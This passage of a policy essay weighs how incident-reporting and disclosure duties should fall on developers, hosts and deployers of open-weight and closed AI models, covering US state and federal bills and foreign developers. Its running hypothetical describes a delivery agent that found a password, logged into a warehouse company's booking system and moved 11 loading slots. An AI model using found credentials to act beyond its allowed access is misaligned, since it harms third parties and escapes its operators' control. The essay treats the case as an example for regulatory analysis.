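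Heavier duties before release also needn't mean fewer open models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that the leading American companies could cooperate on security without risking antitrust cases if they released capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after passing an independent risk evaluation. The think tank admits that the models would have to be strong enough to beat Chinese ones yet safe enough to publish, and that this range may be narrow.

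### Duties that follow control

Matias and Zhang, of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, propose spreading incident reporting across the whole chain of companies that put a model to use. They drafted their proposal for New York, where regulation under the RAISE Act depends on the money and computing power used in training. Their criteria would instead be how autonomously an agent works, where it works and which tools it has. Under this approach, a small model with access to a hospital's systems could matter more than a very large one that only answers questions about recipes.

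The main advantage is that the duty goes to people who have something to report, but each of them may leave the report to somebody else. Suppose a developer, a host and a deployer all know about an incident, and each has an independent 70% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is 97%. If each relies on the other two and the individual chance falls to 20%, the chance of at least one report drops to 49%. A law should therefore make one of them responsible for the first notice. The deployer is usually the best choice because it knows what the agent was supposed to do.

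If the law required hosts to search for incidents, they would have to read their customers' private material. A milder duty would require them to keep basic account records, preserve more when a victim or an authority asks, and pass warnings on to customers. Hosts would find fewer incidents this way, but they could help trace incidents that others found.

Small deployers may also lack the staff to write a good report. Matias and Zhang recommend infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, and common standards for reports and their analysis. They think the RAISE Act gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting, and they want strong rules for documenting conflicts of interest. These suggestions are sensible, but they come from a policy memo and are not based on trial results. Nobody appears to have tested whether deployers report more, or more accurately, when the law makes them responsible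 for reporting.

Congress could affect who gets to try this. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes a proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, which would override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including those of California, New York and Illinois. The act exempts rules about deployers, so states might still be able to regulate companies like Marlow Freight, but not the developers. The draft is also flawed, according to the post, because the ban on state laws would survive if a court struck down the federal transparency duties, leaving developers with neither set of duties.

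### One break-in, three arrangements

We can test the four positions on three versions of the hypothetical Marlow Freight break-in, in which a delivery agent found a password, entered a warehouse company's booking system and moved 11 loading slots. In the first, Marlow's agent runs on a closed model. In the second, as before, it runs on the open-weight model Heron 2, which Marlow rents from the host Cloudbarn. In the third, an unknown person fine-tunes Heron 2 at home and uses it to do the same thing to the same warehouse company.

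The table shows who could perform each duty if they wanted to, whatever the law says.

| Duty | Closed model | Heron 2, rented from Cloudbarn | Modified Heron 2 at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation before release | The developer | Heron 2's developer, for the model; Cloudbarn, for its own settings and filters | Heron 2's developer, for the original only |
| Incident report | Marlow; the developer, if it keeps logs | Marlow; Cloudbarn, for account records and any logs it keeps | The warehouse, for the effects; the unknown person, who probably won't |
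| Vulnerability notice | Any finder can tell the developer, which can fix the model for everyone | Any finder can tell Heron 2's developer and Cloudbarn, which can install the fix | A finder can warn Heron 2's developer, but nobody can make the unknown person install a fix |
| Public account | Marlow and the developer | Marlow, with help from Cloudbarn | The warehouse or the police, probably without the name of the model |

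The four positions largely agree about the closed model. All of them would let the law require a report from its developer, and a rule based on control would also require one from Marlow. The obstacle is existing law, since even the far larger intrusion into Hugging Face arguably fell below the reporting threshold in three states. Lawmakers could fix that without deciding how to treat open-weight models.

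The choice of position matters a good deal for the rented copy of Heron 2. Equal duties for developers would require Heron 2's developer to report an incident it has never heard of. Lighter duties would excuse the developer, which would do little harm as long as the exemption didn't also cover Marlow and Cloudbarn. A law that excused anyone using an "open model" would exempt the only two parties with records. Duties that follow control work best here because they apply directly to Marlow and Cloudbarn.

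Heavier disclosure duties before release could still have helped Marlow. If Heron 2's developer had documented that, when the model gets stuck, it tends to use passwords it finds, Marlow might have required approval for every login from the start.

No reporting rule works well for the copy of Heron 2 run at home by an unknown person. A criminal would ignore a duty to report. A hobbyist whose agent went further than they expected might report it through a simple form that didn't expose them to punishment, though the warehouse would still deserve to know who should pay for the damage. Otherwise, the only useful disclosure is before release, because the warehouse's security staff can then at least read what an unrestricted Heron 2 can do. This is the best argument for asking more of open developers at that stage, although it would not have stopped the break-in.

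Hugging Face's *2024 NTIA Response* (2024) separates risks inherent in the technology from risks that come from how it is released, a distinction that fits these results quite well. What a model can do belongs mostly to the first group, so a common set of tests makes sense for open and closed models. Who can see and stop a running copy depends on the release, so the duty to report incidents can reasonably fall on different people.

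### Whether strict duties push users to unmonitored models

A company might move from a closed model to an open one because it dislikes being watched, or because monitoring has made the closed model more expensive. The second reason seems unlikely to matter much, because most customers who care about the price difference will already have switched. Suppose a closed model costs $10 per million tokens, including $4 for computing, and a hosted open model costs $2. If monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost, which is OpenAI's estimate for the runs it monitors, the closed model's price rises to $10.80, from 5 times the open model's price to 5.4 times.

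These prices are invented, but the general picture matches the Manhattan Institute's account that Chinese open models win largely on price because many hosts compete to offer them. Open models also appeal because they are stable. Companies that built products on AI models told CDT that frequent changes to closed models and their terms made it harder to keep those products working. Neither price nor stability has much to do with disclosure.

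Privacy could matter more than price. A law firm might accept a small price rise but refuse to let a developer keep the firm's traces for two years in case of an investigation. If the firm then ran an open model with no logs, the stricter rule would have made an incident harder to investigate. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by requiring records from deployers too, so that switching models doesn't remove the duty.

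Refusals are the best-documented reason for switching from hosted to open models. Hugging Face switched when hosted models refused to analyse the attack on the company. Safeguards, rather than any disclosure rule, led to that switch.

Researchers could look for an effect after 1 January 2027, when New York's 72-hour reporting rule starts. They could ask hosts whether the use of open models is growing faster than before. The answer would be hard to interpret because one popular new model could change usage more than any law. The duty also applies to developers wherever their customers are, so there would be no unaffected group for comparison.

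### Whether exemptions reward releasing weights

The White House exemption gives developers a reason to publish their weights, since doing so lets them skip the government's tests. This incentive is weak for a company that depends on selling access to its models, because it would lose control of its main product to avoid a voluntary review of at most 30 days. A company that already planned to publish would do so anyway, so the exemption only removes the test.

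The exemption is most likely to influence companies that release both open-weight and closed models, such as Meta. If an executive there is undecided about how to release a model, the chance to avoid a government review may tip the decision toward releasing the weights. There is no public evidence that any developer has released weights for this reason, but a company that had would be unlikely to announce it.

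A law that only requires developers to report incidents they know about could reward them for publishing a model's weights, because they generally can't see how downloaded copies are used. Developers of open-weight models should therefore keep a few duties that don't depend on seeing users' runs or controlling the copies people download. They can maintain an address for reports, answer reports within a set time, publish what they learn, and report incidents from their own training and testing, as other developers do.

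An exemption also gives companies a reason to call a model open when they have published only the weights, or published them under a restrictive licence. Lawmakers can prevent some of this mislabelling by tying each exemption to a particular fact. For example, a developer might not have to supply test access to an authority that can already download the model, but would still have to describe the training data it kept secret.

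### Reaching developers abroad

Disclosure rules that cover only American developers would miss some of the strongest open-weight models. Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable open-weight model from the United States, but The Indian Express reports that three Chinese models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8, scored higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of how well agents complete coding tasks.

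MacCarthy would require all models to comply with American safety rules as a condition of access to the US market. He thinks the exemption for open models wastes bargaining power, because it gives China less reason to cooperate on reducing risks. But market access gives the US less leverage over a company that gives its model away than over one that wants American customers, since the former may earn little from American users.

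American hosts are easier to regulate under US law than Chinese developers. According to the Manhattan Institute, companies with servers, from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks, can offer the Chinese models to their own customers. A US law could require these hosts to obtain basic documentation before they offer a model and to preserve records after an incident. If Moonshot would not supply the documentation for Kimi K3, a host could commission tests itself or drop the model. Large hosts could afford testing more easily than small ones, so the rule would need to let hosts share results.

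Such a rule doesn't cover people who download the weights directly. Tony Peng, a journalist quoted by MacCarthy, objects to bans, arguing that published weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only legitimate American users. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also argues that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. A disclosure duty on hosts has less of this problem than a ban, because the model stays available and honest users have little reason to avoid the duty.

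Some duties need the cooperation of foreign governments. Anthropic's chief executive thinks testing before release has to be global to be effective, and that China might agree to limited cooperation because it has its own reasons to fear biological weapons made with AI. MacCarthy hopes for similarly narrow, technical joint efforts, and cites existing cooperation between American and Chinese police against online scam centres. An agreement to pass on incident reports would require less of either government than one to test models, since neither would have to show the other an unreleased model. It would still depend on Chinese developers hearing about the incidents, and for downloaded copies they would have to hear from hosts, deployers and victims in other countries.
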